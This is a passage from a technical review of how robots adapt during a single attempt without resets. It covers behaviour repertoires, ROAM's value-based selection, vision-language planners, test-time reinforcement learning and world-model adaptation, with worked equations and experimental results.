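For a rover heading to a crater it has never seen, the two aims conflict. Each step towards the crater may take it further from the states in its prior data, and a recovery mechanism would keep turning it around. The rover needs a measure of progress that doesn't depend on that data, such as its distance from the crater's coordinates. If that distance keeps falling and the rover still moves as commanded, it should go on. The kitchen task's distance-based reward provides similar information, but a reward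 given only on success would not.

**Going back can be dangerous**, and if mistakes can be final, a bad return can end the attempt. A density gradient points towards familiar states but carries no information about what lies between. The recovery action of Reichlin and colleagues doesn't account for obstacles, so it could pull the gripper into a glass vase. A rover that has just crossed a crumbling ridge would have to cross it again to reach familiar ground, while the unfamiliar ground ahead may be flat.

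The risk along the route matters as well as the quality of the destination. A map of obstacles would help, and so would the rover's own measurements from the way out. If its wheels slipped on the ridge but grip well now, that is evidence for going on. An agent with a mentor could also ask the mentor for advice.

**A damaged robot can lose the ability to return to earlier states.** *Adapt On-the-Go* (Chen et al.) describes a four-legged robot that damages a leg during a search, where nobody can repair or fetch it. The robot's state includes the angles and speeds of its joints. If one knee no longer bends, the robot can't return to any recorded state in which that knee was bent. A recovery mechanism trying to reach one of those states would keep commanding a movement the leg can't make.

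The robot can detect a failed joint by tracking whether its recovery actions work. If a joint has failed, the robot stops getting closer to familiar states, and the same joint falls short of its commands every time. One failed movement isn't enough evidence, because the foot may only be caught under a stone, so the robot should test the joint again in a different position. If the joint still doesn't respond, the robot has to continue without it. Whether its state is familiar then depends on the policy it uses. Dragging a leg is unfamiliar if the policy was trained only on walking, but not if its training included limping.

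## Switching between behaviours learned beforehand

A robot with a locked knee can keep going if it has already learned to limp. It then only has to choose the right *behaviour*, a complete policy learned before the attempt, instead of learning a new way to move mid-attempt.

Choosing among learned behaviours can be much faster than changing a policy's weights. Even the small neural networks that Chen and colleagues use as policies in *Adapt On-the-Go* have about 80,000 weights each. Fine-tuning requires finding a useful combination of changes to these weights, and a half-changed policy may make the robot fall before it improves. A robot with five behaviours only has to find the best of five, each already a coordinated gait. If it chooses wrongly, it can choose again at the next step, whereas a harmful weight update affects every later action until further updates reverse it. The drawback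 is that the robot gives up most movements outside its *repertoire*, the set of behaviours it can choose from.

### A damaged robot that learns while it walks

*Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) applied this idea to walking robots six years before single-life reinforcement learning had a name. Its motivating example was the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, where people had to rescue many of the disaster-response robots after hardware failures. In the paper, a robot with undiagnosed damage must walk to a series of targets, and it learns how the damage affects its walking on the way.

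The robot has six legs and 18 joints, and 36 numbers describe each gait. Before the robot sets out, an algorithm called MAP-Elites builds a repertoire of gaits in a simulator of the intact robot. It divides the surrounding ground into cells and assigns each gait to the cell the robot would reach after three seconds of walking. Starting from random gaits, it repeatedly picks a stored gait, alters it slightly and simulates the result. It keeps the new gait if its cell is empty or if it scores better than the gait already stored there. Each of the two repertoires for this robot holds about 1,500 gaits, more than the "hundreds" mentioned in the paper's abstract.

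The method assumes that gaits which hardly use the damaged leg still work roughly as they did in simulation. The robot therefore doesn't learn to walk again. It learns how far the simulator's predictions are off, using a statistical model called a Gaussian process. After one trial of a gait $a_1$, the corrected prediction for any gait $a$ is

$$\mu(a) = M(a) + \frac{k(a,a_1)}{k(a_1,a_1)+\sigma^2}\,\bigl(d_1 - M(a_1)\bigr),$$

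where $M$ is the simulator's prediction, $d_1$ is the movement the robot measured, $k$ is the similarity between two gaits, and $\sigma^2$ allows for measurement noise. Suppose the simulator predicted 40 cm forwards and the robot managed 25 cm. The prediction for that gait falls by almost 15 cm, the prediction for a gait half as similar falls by about 7 cm, and predictions for very different gaits stay the same. One trial thus corrects a whole neighbourhood of the repertoire.

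The robot chooses a gait with a tree search, which simulates many sequences of gaits and accounts for the uncertainty of each prediction. Reaching the target adds 100 points, and hitting an obstacle subtracts 1,000. The robot carries out only the first gait of the best sequence, for three seconds. It then updates its predictions and plans again from where it ended up.

Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues simulated three injuries on flat and rough ground, with 30 targets in each run. For the worst injury, they shortened a back leg and removed a middle one. On flat ground with the second repertoire, the robot with this injury needed about 12 three-second actions per target, compared with about 19 when it planned with the uncorrected predictions and 7 for an intact robot. Across all injuries and terrains, the damaged robot reached its targets at 52% to 80% of the intact robot's pace with learning,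 and at 38% to 68% without it.

A third version had no repertoire and searched directly among all settings of the 36 numbers. It had 100 actions to reach each target before moving on to the next, and it reached none in about 600 actions. On a wheeled robot with only two numbers to control, the same kind of search took 26 actions per target, almost as few as the 22 needed with the repertoire. A repertoire is therefore most useful when the full range of possible movements is too large to search during the attempt.

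The researchers also removed a middle leg from a real robot and ran it five times in each of two arenas. It needed a median of 13 actions per target in one arena and 18 in the other, compared with 28 and 25 without learning. Thirteen actions amount to 39 seconds of walking, but the robot also stood still for up to a minute before each action while it planned. It had a map of the obstacles and external cameras that tracked its position, which a robot under rubble would not have.

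### One value function per behaviour

ROAM (Robust Autonomous Modulation) chooses a previously learned behaviour at every step, many times a second, without planning. Chen and colleagues first posted the method in 2023 and published it in the proceedings of the Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents in 2026.

The robot starts with $n$ behaviours. Each has a policy $\pi_i$, a Q-function $Q_i$ and a buffer $\mathcal{D}_i$ of the experience it collected in training, with rewards recalculated for the new task. The value of behaviour $i$ in state $s$ is its average Q-value there,

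$$V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid s)}\,[Q_i(s,a)],$$

which ROAM estimates from five sampled actions. In principle, the robot could just follow the behaviour with the highest value. But each value function has learned only from the states its own behaviour visited, and pretrained values are often too high elsewhere.

Before the attempt, ROAM therefore trains the value functions further on the existing buffers, with the loss

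$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bellman}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}.$$

The first term is the usual squared error between each Q-value and its bootstrapped target. The second is a *cross-entropy* loss, the standard loss for training classifiers. For a state $s$ from the buffer of behaviour $i$, it equals

$$-\log c_i(s), \qquad c_i(s) = \frac{e^{V_i(s)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{V_k(s)}}.$$

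The fraction $c_i(s)$ is a *softmax*, which turns the values into probabilities that sum to 1. The loss is small when the behaviour that actually visited the state also has the highest value there. Its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}}{\partial V_i(s)} = c_i(s) - 1 < 0, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}}{\partial V_k(s)} = c_k(s) > 0 \quad (k \neq i).$$

Training moves each value against its gradient, which raises the value of the behaviour that was running when the state was recorded and lowers the values of all the others. These changes are large when another behaviour has a higher value, and become small once the correct behaviour's value is a few points above the rest.

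At every step of the attempt, ROAM samples behaviour $i$ with probability $c_i(s)$ and takes one action from its policy. If there are only two behaviours and one has a value five points higher, it is chosen more than 99% of the time. In the simulated tests, the values are in the hundreds or above and typically differ by much more than five points, so ROAM should usually choose the behaviour with the highest value.

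ROAM can also fine-tune the chosen policy on the new experience. It uses a separate copy of the original Q-functions for this, because the cross-entropy loss is designed to distort the Q-values. The distorted values help the robot choose a behaviour, but they are not accurate estimates of how good each action is, so they are unsuitable for training the policies.

### How the loss reverses a wrong choice

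Suppose a robot can walk or limp, and one of its knees has just locked. In this state, the value function for walking returns 10 and the one for limping returns 8. The 8 is correct, but the 10 is an overestimate because only one in ten recorded visits to this state comes from walking. Without the extra loss, the robot would choose walking with 88% probability.

For each visit that limping recorded, the gradient is −0.88 for limping's value and +0.88 for walking's. Training therefore raises the first and lowers the second, while the Bellman term pulls them back towards 8 and 10. If those two targets stay fixed, the forces balance where

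$$V_i(s) = T_i(s) + \frac{\beta}{2(1-\beta)}\left[1 - \frac{c_i(s)}{f_i(s)}\right].$$

Here $T_i$ is the Bellman target and $f_i$ is behaviour $i$'s share of the recorded visits (0.9 for limping and 0.1 for walking). A behaviour loses value when its chance of selection exceeds its share of the visits. Solving the two equations together for several values of $\beta$ gives the following results.

| $\beta$ | Value of walking | Value of limping | Chance of choosing limping |
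|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 52% |
| 0.9 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 83% |

At $\beta = 0.5$ the order has just reversed. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the chance of choosing limping approaches 90%, which is its share of the visits. The value functions are then a classifier that estimates which behaviour's data the state came from, with no information about reward.

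The loss treats overestimates and correct values the same way. Suppose instead that limping has a correct value of 10, walking has a correct value of 8, and nine out of ten visits come from walking. By the same arithmetic, a $\beta$ of 0.5 now makes the agent choose walking, even though limping is better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that $\beta$ must not be too large in such a case. They also note that no $\beta$ can correct the choice when the worse behaviour is both more familiar and already overrated.

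### What the theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this reversal. Let $p_i(s)$ be the frequency with which behaviour $i$ visits state $s$. If $p_i(s)$ is much smaller than $p_j(s)$ for some other behaviour $j$, then a large enough $\beta$ below 1 ensures that $V_i(s) \le V_j(s)$.

The proof starts from the same balance as the example and adds a factor for the chance of staying in the same state. When behaviour $i$ has rarely visited the state, $f_i$ is tiny, so the bracket becomes strongly negative. The factor $\beta/(1-\beta)$ grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches 1. The correction can therefore outweigh any finite initial advantage of behaviour $i$, and the proof assumes that the advantage is finite.

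The theorem also assumes that training has fully converged and that each state has its own exact value, with no error from sampling or neural network approximation. Real robots have continuous states, so ROAM depends on its networks to generalise from similar states. The theorem gives no method for finding a suitable $\beta$.

More importantly, the theorem concerns the order of the learned values, not what happens to the robot, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the chosen behaviour will perform no worse than the most familiar one. For example, walking may be the most familiar behaviour on ice that looks like the training floor, but the robot could still slip. The theorem also doesn't apply to states that no behaviour has experienced.

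### Frozen joints and slippery feet

Chen and colleagues tested ROAM on a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, which had to walk in two changing environments. Each attempt could last up to 10,000 time steps, or a little over eight minutes.

In the frozen-joint test, the robot has to walk 10 metres with nine limping behaviours to choose from, each learned with a different joint stiff. Every 100 steps (five seconds), the simulator stiffens a different one of the three joints that the prior data don't cover. None of the behaviours was learned for the current injury, so the robot has to use one learned for a similar injury.

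In the friction test, the robot has four behaviours, each learned with one slippery foot. Every 50 steps, the simulator changes which feet slip. One or two feet slip at a time, and they slip more than any foot did in the prior data.

In both tests, ROAM finished on average in less than half the steps of the next best method. One alternative was a separate classifier that picks a behaviour from the current state. Another, RMA, trains a single policy with a module that estimates the conditions. RMA had unlimited practice in the source environments, while the other methods had only the fixed data.

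The value functions changed as intended. In the frozen-joint test, a behaviour's average value stayed at 779 in its own states but fell from 746 to 543 in states that other behaviours had visited. In the friction test, the average value in other behaviours' states fell only from 1,218 to 1,193, but that doubled the gap between the two groups of states.

A further comparison separates choosing from changing weights. The table gives the average number of steps to complete the task, with the published margins.

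| Method | Changing friction | Frozen joints |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a single policy | 8,089 ± 868 | 3,797 ± 1,029 |
| ROAM, selection only | 1,268 ± 334 | 1,565 ± 339 |
| ROAM, selection and fine-tuning | 1,018 ± 225 | 1,199 ± 439 |

Selection alone accounts for 96% of the difference between the first and last rows in the friction test, and 86% in the frozen-joint test. Fine-tuning the chosen behaviours cut the remaining steps by about a fifth, but the margins overlap, so this gain is uncertain. The comparison slightly favours selection, because the single policy had to learn from all the behaviours' data at once and may have started worse than any of them. However, that disadvantage is unlikely to explain the sixfold difference in the friction test.

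The weight $\beta$ has a large effect when it is very small.

| $\beta$ | Friction: average steps | Friction: steps with a switch | Joints: average steps | Joints: steps with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7,610 | 17% | 2,698 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 2,082 | 16% | 1,331 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 772 | 12% | 628 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 1,466 | 9% | 735 | 13% |

With $\beta = 0.01$, the robot switched between behaviours often in the friction test but took almost as long as with fine-tuning alone. Having several behaviours helped little without reliable values for choosing between them. The rate of switching doesn't predict success. The fastest robots switched at about 12% of steps in both tests, while the slowest switched more often than that in one test and less often in the other.

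The paper's main experiments also use $\beta = 0.5$, but the reported results are 1,018 and 1,199 steps instead of 772 and 628, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Gaps of a few hundred steps between versions of ROAM may therefore mean little. Chen and colleagues also chose $\beta$ by trying four values on the same tasks, which amounts to several extra lives. But $\beta$ doesn't need to be chosen precisely, because the three larger values all beat every other method.

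Because the loss favours familiar behaviours, a robot might ignore a useful one that has little recorded data. To test this, the researchers cut one behaviour's buffer from 40,000 transitions to 5,000 and put the robot in conditions that suited that behaviour. The robot still chose it at 53% of steps, down from 78%, and took 591 steps instead of 574. A large repertoire might also make the right behaviour harder to select. With all 13 behaviours from both tests, the robot needed 1,141 steps in the friction test and 871 in the frozen-joint test, so the irrelevant behaviours did no clear harm.

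### Luggage and roller skates

Chen and colleagues tested a real Go1 robot with five behaviours: normal walking and four gaits learned with a joint frozen in one of the legs. The robot learned all of them in the real world, with 18,000 steps for walking and 3,000 more for each of the others. It then faced three tasks unlike anything in its training. In the first, it pulled a 6.2 kg box tied to a back leg. In the second, people added and removed weight along the way, between 2.4 and 4.2 kg. In the third, it wore roller skates on its front feet.

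The researchers ran three trials per method on each task and counted "falls or readjustments". The table gives the average time in seconds, followed by the average number of falls or readjustments.

| Method | Heavy luggage | Changing load | Roller skates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking only | 45.3 s; 2.3 | 32 s; 1 | Did not finish |
| Separate classifier | 42.7 s; 3 | 28.3 s; 1.3 | 62.3 s; 2.7 |
| ROAM | 25.7 s; 0.7 | 24.3 s; 0.3 | 27.3 s; 1 |

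When pulling the luggage, ROAM often chose the gait learned with a frozen joint in the leg tied to the box. That gait relies on the other three legs, which could pull the box steadily. On skates, the robot did best with behaviours that pushed mainly with the back legs. None of the five behaviours had been made for these situations, but parts of them were useful.

It isn't clear that the robot did all this without help. The paper states that it adapted without human intervention, but doesn't explain what a readjustment was or who made it. An appendix mentions a *reset policy* from earlier work, a learned routine for resetting the robot, which the robot may have run itself after falling. The rules of a single life would allow that, but if a person turned or lifted the robot, the attempt should have ended there. The averages imply about six falls or readjustments for ROAM in nine trials, against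 about 21 for the classifier, but the experiment can't show how often ROAM would have finished with nobody present. ROAM's lead with the changing load is also small, at four seconds over three trials.

### Trying both options from the same state

ROAM's buffers record what happened when a limping robot limped, but not what would have happened if it had started walking from the same state. The cross-entropy loss can only substitute a guess for this missing information. *RoboAware* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supplies it with a simulator that can save and restore a scene.

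One system gives robot arms two methods for carrying out a skill such as picking up a cup. The first combines separate modules for vision, grasp selection and motion planning. The second is a neural policy that turns camera images directly into movements. A skill has five stages, and the system can choose between the two methods at every stage except the one where it proposes a grasp. In training, it saves the scene at each decision, tries one method, restores the scene and tries the other. A small vision-language model then learns a Q-value for each method from the paired outcomes. At deployment, the system can't restore the scene. It chooses the method with the higher Q-value and continues from the result.

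Choosing again at each stage was much better than choosing once. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for robots with two arms, the system succeeded in 90.0% of trials. It succeeded in 51.9% when it had to keep its first choice for the whole task, and in 55.6% when it always switched at the same stage. The paired outcomes mattered about as much. When the system learned values only from the options the robot had taken, it succeeded in 53.8% of trials. These differences were smaller on the two other benchmarks. The full system scored 73.8% on one and 90.0% on the other, while the version with a single choice scored 59.3% and 70.0%.

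The test scenes had new layouts, but the tasks were the ones the system had trained on. Zhou and colleagues could rehearse both options because they knew the tasks in advance and had a simulator for them. This isn't possible in a collapsed building, where nobody can save the scene and try both routes.

### Choosing by reasoning about what has failed

ROAM chooses a behaviour based on the robot's current state. In the paper's text, ROAM keeps updating its selection values during the attempt, but in the pseudocode it updates only the policies and the original Q-functions. If the selection values stay fixed, a robot that returns to the same dead end will tend to make the same choice again.

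VLM-PC (Vision-Language Model Predictive Control), from *Commonsense Reasoning for Legged Robot Adaptation with Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2024), gives the robot a record of what it has tried. GPT-4o, a model that processes images and text, chooses the skills of a Go1 legged robot and whether each should last a short, medium or long time. The six skills are walking forwards, walking backwards, turning left, turning right, crawling and climbing. The robot's built-in controller moves the legs, and nobody trains the model for the task.

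Before each skill, the model receives the view from the robot's head camera together with all earlier images, prompts and answers from the attempt. The prompt asks it to work through four steps:

1. Assess what progress the previous skills have made.
2. Write a new plan several skills long.
3. Compare this plan with the previous one and keep whichever fits the scene better.
4. Give the first skill of the chosen plan as the next command.

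The robot carries out that one skill, and the process repeats. A plan that starts with crawling under a couch can also include backing out if the way is blocked. The model lacks information about how well the robot crawls, so it needs the result of that step before it can settle the rest of the plan.

The researchers built five obstacle courses in which the robot had to find a red chew toy without a map. They designed the courses so that the robot would get stuck. Each version of the system had five trials per course, and each trial allowed up to 100 seconds of movement. The table gives the number of successes.

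| Course | VLM-PC | One skill planned at a time | No history | Random skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor 1: couch with a dead end, then a cushion to climb | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor 2: couch to crawl under, then stools with too narrow a gap | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Outdoor 1: bushes to go around, then small logs | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outdoor 2: bamboo to go around, then a bench to crawl under | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
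| Outdoor 3: kerb, dirt hill and wooden plank | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total out of 25 | 16 (64%) | 9 (36%) | 5 (20%) | 3 (12%) |

Removing the history hurt performance the most. Without it, the model could detect an obstacle but had no record that the robot had already failed to pass it, and the robot often stayed stuck. On the last course, however, the version without history succeeded as often as the full one and took less time on average (50 seconds against 62). This is consistent with the explanation, because on that course the robot mostly has to keep going over obstacles and seldom needs to remember a failed route.

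The benefit of planning several skills ahead is less certain. It appears on only three of the five courses, and the difference between 16 and 9 successes in 25 trials could be partly luck. The evidence for including history is stronger, since the version without it succeeded only 5 times.

In another test, Chen and colleagues gave the model a few photographs from the course, labelled with the best skill to use at each place. Success rose to five out of five on both courses where they tried this. But somebody has to visit the course first and work out what to do there, which a single-life task rules out. Because the camera was on the robot's head, the model also sometimes failed to recognise that the body was still caught on an obstacle the head had cleared. Photographs could not fix this.

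### Current models that continue after a failure

Newer models can write and run programs that control a robot, and they can check more than a camera image. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboScript, a system in which a frozen language model controls a two-armed robot. After every action, the model receives the commanded pose, the pose the arm reached, how far the gripper is open and whether it holds anything. The model can therefore detect when a command ran without achieving its purpose, which is hard to see in a camera image when the gripper covers the object.

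Before deployment, the system prepares for each task by studying one demonstration and practising in a simulator. It writes what it learns into a text file, which contains the steps of the task, the role of each object, how to grasp objects relative to their parts, and lessons from failures. The model's weights never change. Before testing, the researchers freeze the file and the set of skills the model can call.

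A failed action doesn't end a test run. The robot moves its arms to a safe pose, looks at the scene again and continues. Nothing resets the objects, so if a bottle falls over, the robot has to pick it up from where it fell. The model also chooses which arm to use for each grasp instead of copying the demonstration, and it checks the final scene before declaring the task done.

With GPT-6.1-Sol, RoboScript succeeded in 83.4% of 1,000 test runs on the 50 RoboTwin tasks. The best conventionally trained policy averaged 61.7%, although it had 50 demonstrations per task. The two had about the same success rate in scenes like the demonstrations. When the simulator varied lighting, textures, table height and clutter, RoboScript's success rate held steady, while the trained policy's fell to 41.8%.

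Fang and colleagues tested how much a robot gains by continuing after a failed action. On ten tasks, with 200 runs per version, success fell from 78.5% to 69.0% when a run ended at its first failed action. Forcing the robot to use the arm from the demonstration reduced success to 75.0%, a smaller and less certain loss. Recovery therefore rescued roughly one run in ten, which is a useful gain, but most of the successes didn't depend on it.

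A single-life robot also has to recognise when it has finished. If it leaves the rubble mistakenly believing it has the object, it fails just as it would if it got stuck. In 28% to 29% of RoboScript's failed runs, the agent had accepted a scene that the simulator's official check rejected.

The preparation relies heavily on resets, because the simulator has to restore scenes so that the model can retry and compare actions, but the robot gets no resets during the test run. The practice covers the same tasks as the test. The system is also slow, because each run takes about 55 calls to the model and the robot waits during each one.

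The evidence that the system can continue after a failed action comes only from simulation. In tests on a physical robot, the researchers transferred the text files to a different pair of arms and succeeded in 30 of 40 runs on four tasks, from pressing a bell to stacking bowls. But the system planned each sequence of actions in advance and the robot carried it out without replanning, so these runs didn't test recovery.

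### When no behaviour fits

All of these methods can fail if the repertoire contains no suitable behaviour. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues expect that a damaged robot could often walk better with a gait outside its repertoire, but their method can't find such a gait. VLM-PC assumes that its six skills are enough to get through the course. If the only way forward is to push a door open, reasoning about walking, crawling and climbing won't help. RoboScript's model can combine its skills in new ways, but Fang and colleagues leave writing new skills after a failure to future work.

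Switching between learned behaviours can help a robot handle situations slightly beyond those it trained for. The simulated Go1 coped with frozen joints that none of its learned limps covered, and the real one crossed the floor on skates using behaviours it had learned for other reasons. In both cases, some behaviour was at least partly suited to the situation. Chen and colleagues expect ROAM to fail when the situation is too different from anything the behaviours were learned for, such as when a robot that has only practised with one bad leg loses the use of two.

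ROAM also has no built-in way to detect this. Its probabilities depend only on the differences between values, so if every value drops by 500, the cross-entropy loss stays the same and ROAM picks the least bad behaviour with the same probability as before. Comparing predicted with measured movement, as the six-legged robot does, could reveal the problem but wouldn't supply the missing gait. To get that gait, the robot has to change one of its behaviours during the attempt.

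## Updating the model during the attempt without a reward

A robot that changes its behaviour during an attempt needs a way to tell improvements from mistakes. A reward that comes only at success can't help, because by then the attempt is over. QWALE replaces that reward with a bonus, computed by a discriminator, for resembling good prior data. Newer methods learn from an estimate of progress, from a reward model trained beforehand, or from errors in the robot's predictions.

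### Estimated progress as a reward

*On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents TT-VLA, a method that updates a vision-language-action (VLA) policy while it runs. VLA policies are large pretrained robot policies such as OpenVLA. During a run, the robot gets no resets, human help or access to its training data. This is close to the single-life setting, although a run lasts only 160 steps.

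At every step, a second pretrained model receives the images so far and the instruction, and estimates how much of the task is complete. This estimate $p_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and the reward is its change:

$$r_t = p_t - p_{t-1}.$$

If moving a banana towards a plate raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.53, the action earns 0.03. If the gripper then moves away and the estimate drops to 0.49, that action earns −0.04.

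TT-VLA uses these rewards in a simplified version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy. It maximises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(u_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(u_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad u_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)}.$$

The ratio $u_t$ is the probability of taking action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$ under the new policy, divided by its probability under the old policy. The *advantage* $\hat{A}_t$ is a score of how good the action is. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a good action is 20% more likely under the new policy than under the old one, making it even more likely does not increase the objective further.

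Ordinary PPO computes the advantage with a learned value function. Liu and colleagues leave this function out of TT-VLA because a single run provides too little data to learn reliable values and because the robot has to keep acting while it learns. TT-VLA instead sets $\hat{A}_t = r_t$, so an action becomes more likely if progress rose after it and less likely if progress fell.

They also give a mathematical reason. Suppose the value of a state is the progress still to be made, $V(s_t) = 1 - p_{t-1}$. The error term from which PPO builds its advantages is then

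$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = (\gamma - 1)(1 - p_t).$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is zero for every action, so the policy learns nothing. With a smaller $\gamma$, it is negative for every action until the task is complete. This calculation holds only for a value function based on the assumption that the robot will finish from any state. A value function that estimated the actual chance of finishing could still distinguish good actions from bad ones, so the practical reasons are stronger than this one.

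TT-VLA updates the policy every eight steps, or about 20 times per run, and trains only a small set of weights added to the original model. In the published pseudocode, each batch of eight steps produces a single update. The policy has not changed since it took those steps, so $u_t = 1$ for every action and the clip has no effect. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, only the learning rate and the small number of trainable weights kept the updates small.

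### Small gains on a table

Liu and colleagues tested TT-VLA on four VLA policies, using a simulated arm that had to put an object on a plate or in another container. They did 240 runs in each of 15 kinds of unfamiliar situation. The table gives OpenVLA's success rates for changes in the physical set-up.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with TT-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Object and plate in new positions | 31.7% | 34.6% |
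| Arm in a new starting pose | 41.3% | 42.1% |
| Object moved at the fifth step | 36.3% | 42.9% |
| Average | 36.4% | 39.8% |

The gain was largest when the object moved during the run, but it was only 16 more successes in 240 runs. Any one of these differences could be luck, but together they are more convincing because success rose in 56 of the 60 combinations of policy and situation and fell in none.

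The gains depended on how the researchers updated the model. On three of the tasks, they also tried updating OpenVLA after every step instead of every eight, and it did worse on all three than with no updates. Two methods borrowed from language models also made it worse on all three, by up to about 3 percentage points. One trained the model to predict the words of its instruction better, and the other rewarded the action that most of the model's samples agreed on, so neither measured whether the robot was making progress on the task.

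A real Franka arm had to put a banana, lemon or apple on a plate, with a changed starting pose, background or plate. Liu and colleagues report that TT-VLA improved on OpenVLA in these tests, which had ten trials on each of nine tasks. In one run, the robot put the banana in the wrong place, picked it up again and put it on the plate. But a frozen policy also reacts to new camera images, so this example can't show that the updates caused the recovery.

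### When the way forward leads backwards

A one-step reward penalises a necessary detour. Suppose the rescue robot has reached a slab, and its estimated progress is 0.50. To get to the object, it has to back up for four steps, each lowering the estimate by 0.05, and then follow a side passage for five steps, each raising it by 0.14. The estimate falls to 0.30 and then rises to 1.

TT-VLA gives the first backward step an advantage of −0.05, whereas counting all the later rewards with $\gamma = 0.99$ would give it about +0.46. Each TT-VLA update therefore makes backing up less likely, while pushing against the slab earns zero. VLM-PC's robot could back out of dead ends because its language model kept a record of failed skills, but TT-VLA's reward would penalize the same move.

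Learning can also stop if the robot stays where it is, because the progress estimate then stays the same, every reward is zero, and the updates leave the weights unchanged. TT-VLA omits PPO's usual bonus for randomness, which might have got the robot moving again. Noise in the progress estimates would still change the weights somewhat, but not necessarily for the better.

In one comparison, Liu and colleagues found a success rate of 57.1% with one-step rewards and 55.0% with rewards summed over several steps. But moving fruit across an open table seldom requires a detour. A better progress estimator could reduce the problem by accounting for the slab blocking the way. Its estimate would then fall at the slab and rise as the robot backed out.

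### A reward model learned beforehand

A simulator can compute rewards that a real robot can't measure. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez, 2026) therefore trains a network to predict the reward in simulation and uses its predictions after the robot breaks down. This suits the single-life setting, where the reward function stays the same.

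The reward predictor is part of a *world model*, a set of networks that predict what will happen next. In this design, called DreamerV3, an encoder compresses each observation $x_t$ into a state $z_t$. A memory $h_t$ summarises earlier states and actions, and a dynamics network predicts $z_t$ from the memory alone. The reward predictor takes $h_t$ and $z_t$ as input. The policy trains on sequences that the world model generates, so it can practise actions the robot never carries out.

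When a wheel locks, the effects of the robot's actions change but its goal does not. Orsula and colleagues therefore freeze the encoder and reward predictor and update only the memory and dynamics networks. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \text{KL}\left(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)\right),$$

where $q$ is the encoder's estimate of the state after the new observation and $p$ is the prediction made without it. The robot can reduce this loss just by acting and observing. Its policy then trains on the corrected world model, with 2,048 policy updates for each real step, and all rewards come from the frozen predictor.

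The researchers tested three failures:

- A rover had to cross rough ground with its front-right wheel locked, so that it could neither steer nor turn.
- A spacecraft had to follow a moving target after losing three of its 12 thrusters.
- A robot arm had to drive a bolt into a nut with a screwdriver bent by 15 degrees.

Pretraining took 20 million steps across 512 parallel simulations, with random variation in properties such as gravity and friction. A single simulated robot then had 60 minutes to adapt, or 36,000 to 180,000 steps depending on the robot. The researchers repeated each test with three random seeds.

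The unadapted policies failed at all three tasks. With reward-free adaptation, the robots quickly regained part of their performance, though less than robots that received the true rewards. The reward-free robots' performance then became erratic and declined, especially on the spacecraft and screwdriver tasks.

Orsula and colleagues attribute the decline to the changing dynamics, which probably move the model's internal states away from those on which the reward predictor trained. Freezing the encoder doesn't prevent this, because both the encoder and the reward predictor take the memory $h_t$ as input, and the network that produces $h_t$ keeps changing. The robot may also fail to detect the decline, because its only reward signal comes from the same unreliable predictor.

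The paper doesn't state whether the simulator reset the robots during the 60 minutes. It mentions unchanged "termination conditions" and a frozen network that predicts whether an episode will continue, which both suggest ordinary episodes with resets. The experiment therefore supports adaptation without a reward, but not necessarily without resets. It also ran entirely in simulation, and the training needs more power than space-grade computers can supply.

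### Deciding when to start and stop learning

The robot could limit such a decline by updating its model only after something has changed and stopping once it has adapted. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) describes a system that does this. The system uses prediction errors to determine when to learn, but it still learns from measured rewards.

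The system also uses DreamerV3. At each step, it predicts the next 15 steps and later compares the predictions with what happened. For a measured variable $x$, such as the speed of a joint, the error is

$$e_t = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15} \left|\hat{x}_{t+i} - x_{t+i}\right|.$$

The system averages this error over all variables and computes a separate error for the reward. Fine-tuning begins if either error differs from its recent average by more than three standard deviations. It ends when the prediction errors, the reward and several training measures have stabilized.

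Domberg and Schildbach halved the gear ratio of a random joint in a simulated two-legged walker, and it was walking again within 10,000 time steps, or about two minutes of simulated time. A simulated four-legged robot with a slowed hind leg took an average of about four minutes over nine runs to stabilise its gait. In another run, the training measures never settled and the adaptation failed.

They also moved a policy from simulation to a real model car, which drove jerkily and crashed. After about eight minutes of fine-tuning it drove steadily, and after about 33 minutes it earned roughly the same reward as in simulation. The researchers then put socks on the car's rear wheels. It began to spin out in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but its average prediction error hardly rose. Averaging over all the variables hid a jump in the error for its turning rate. Without a measured reward,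 this trigger might have missed the change, though checking each variable separately would probably have caught it.

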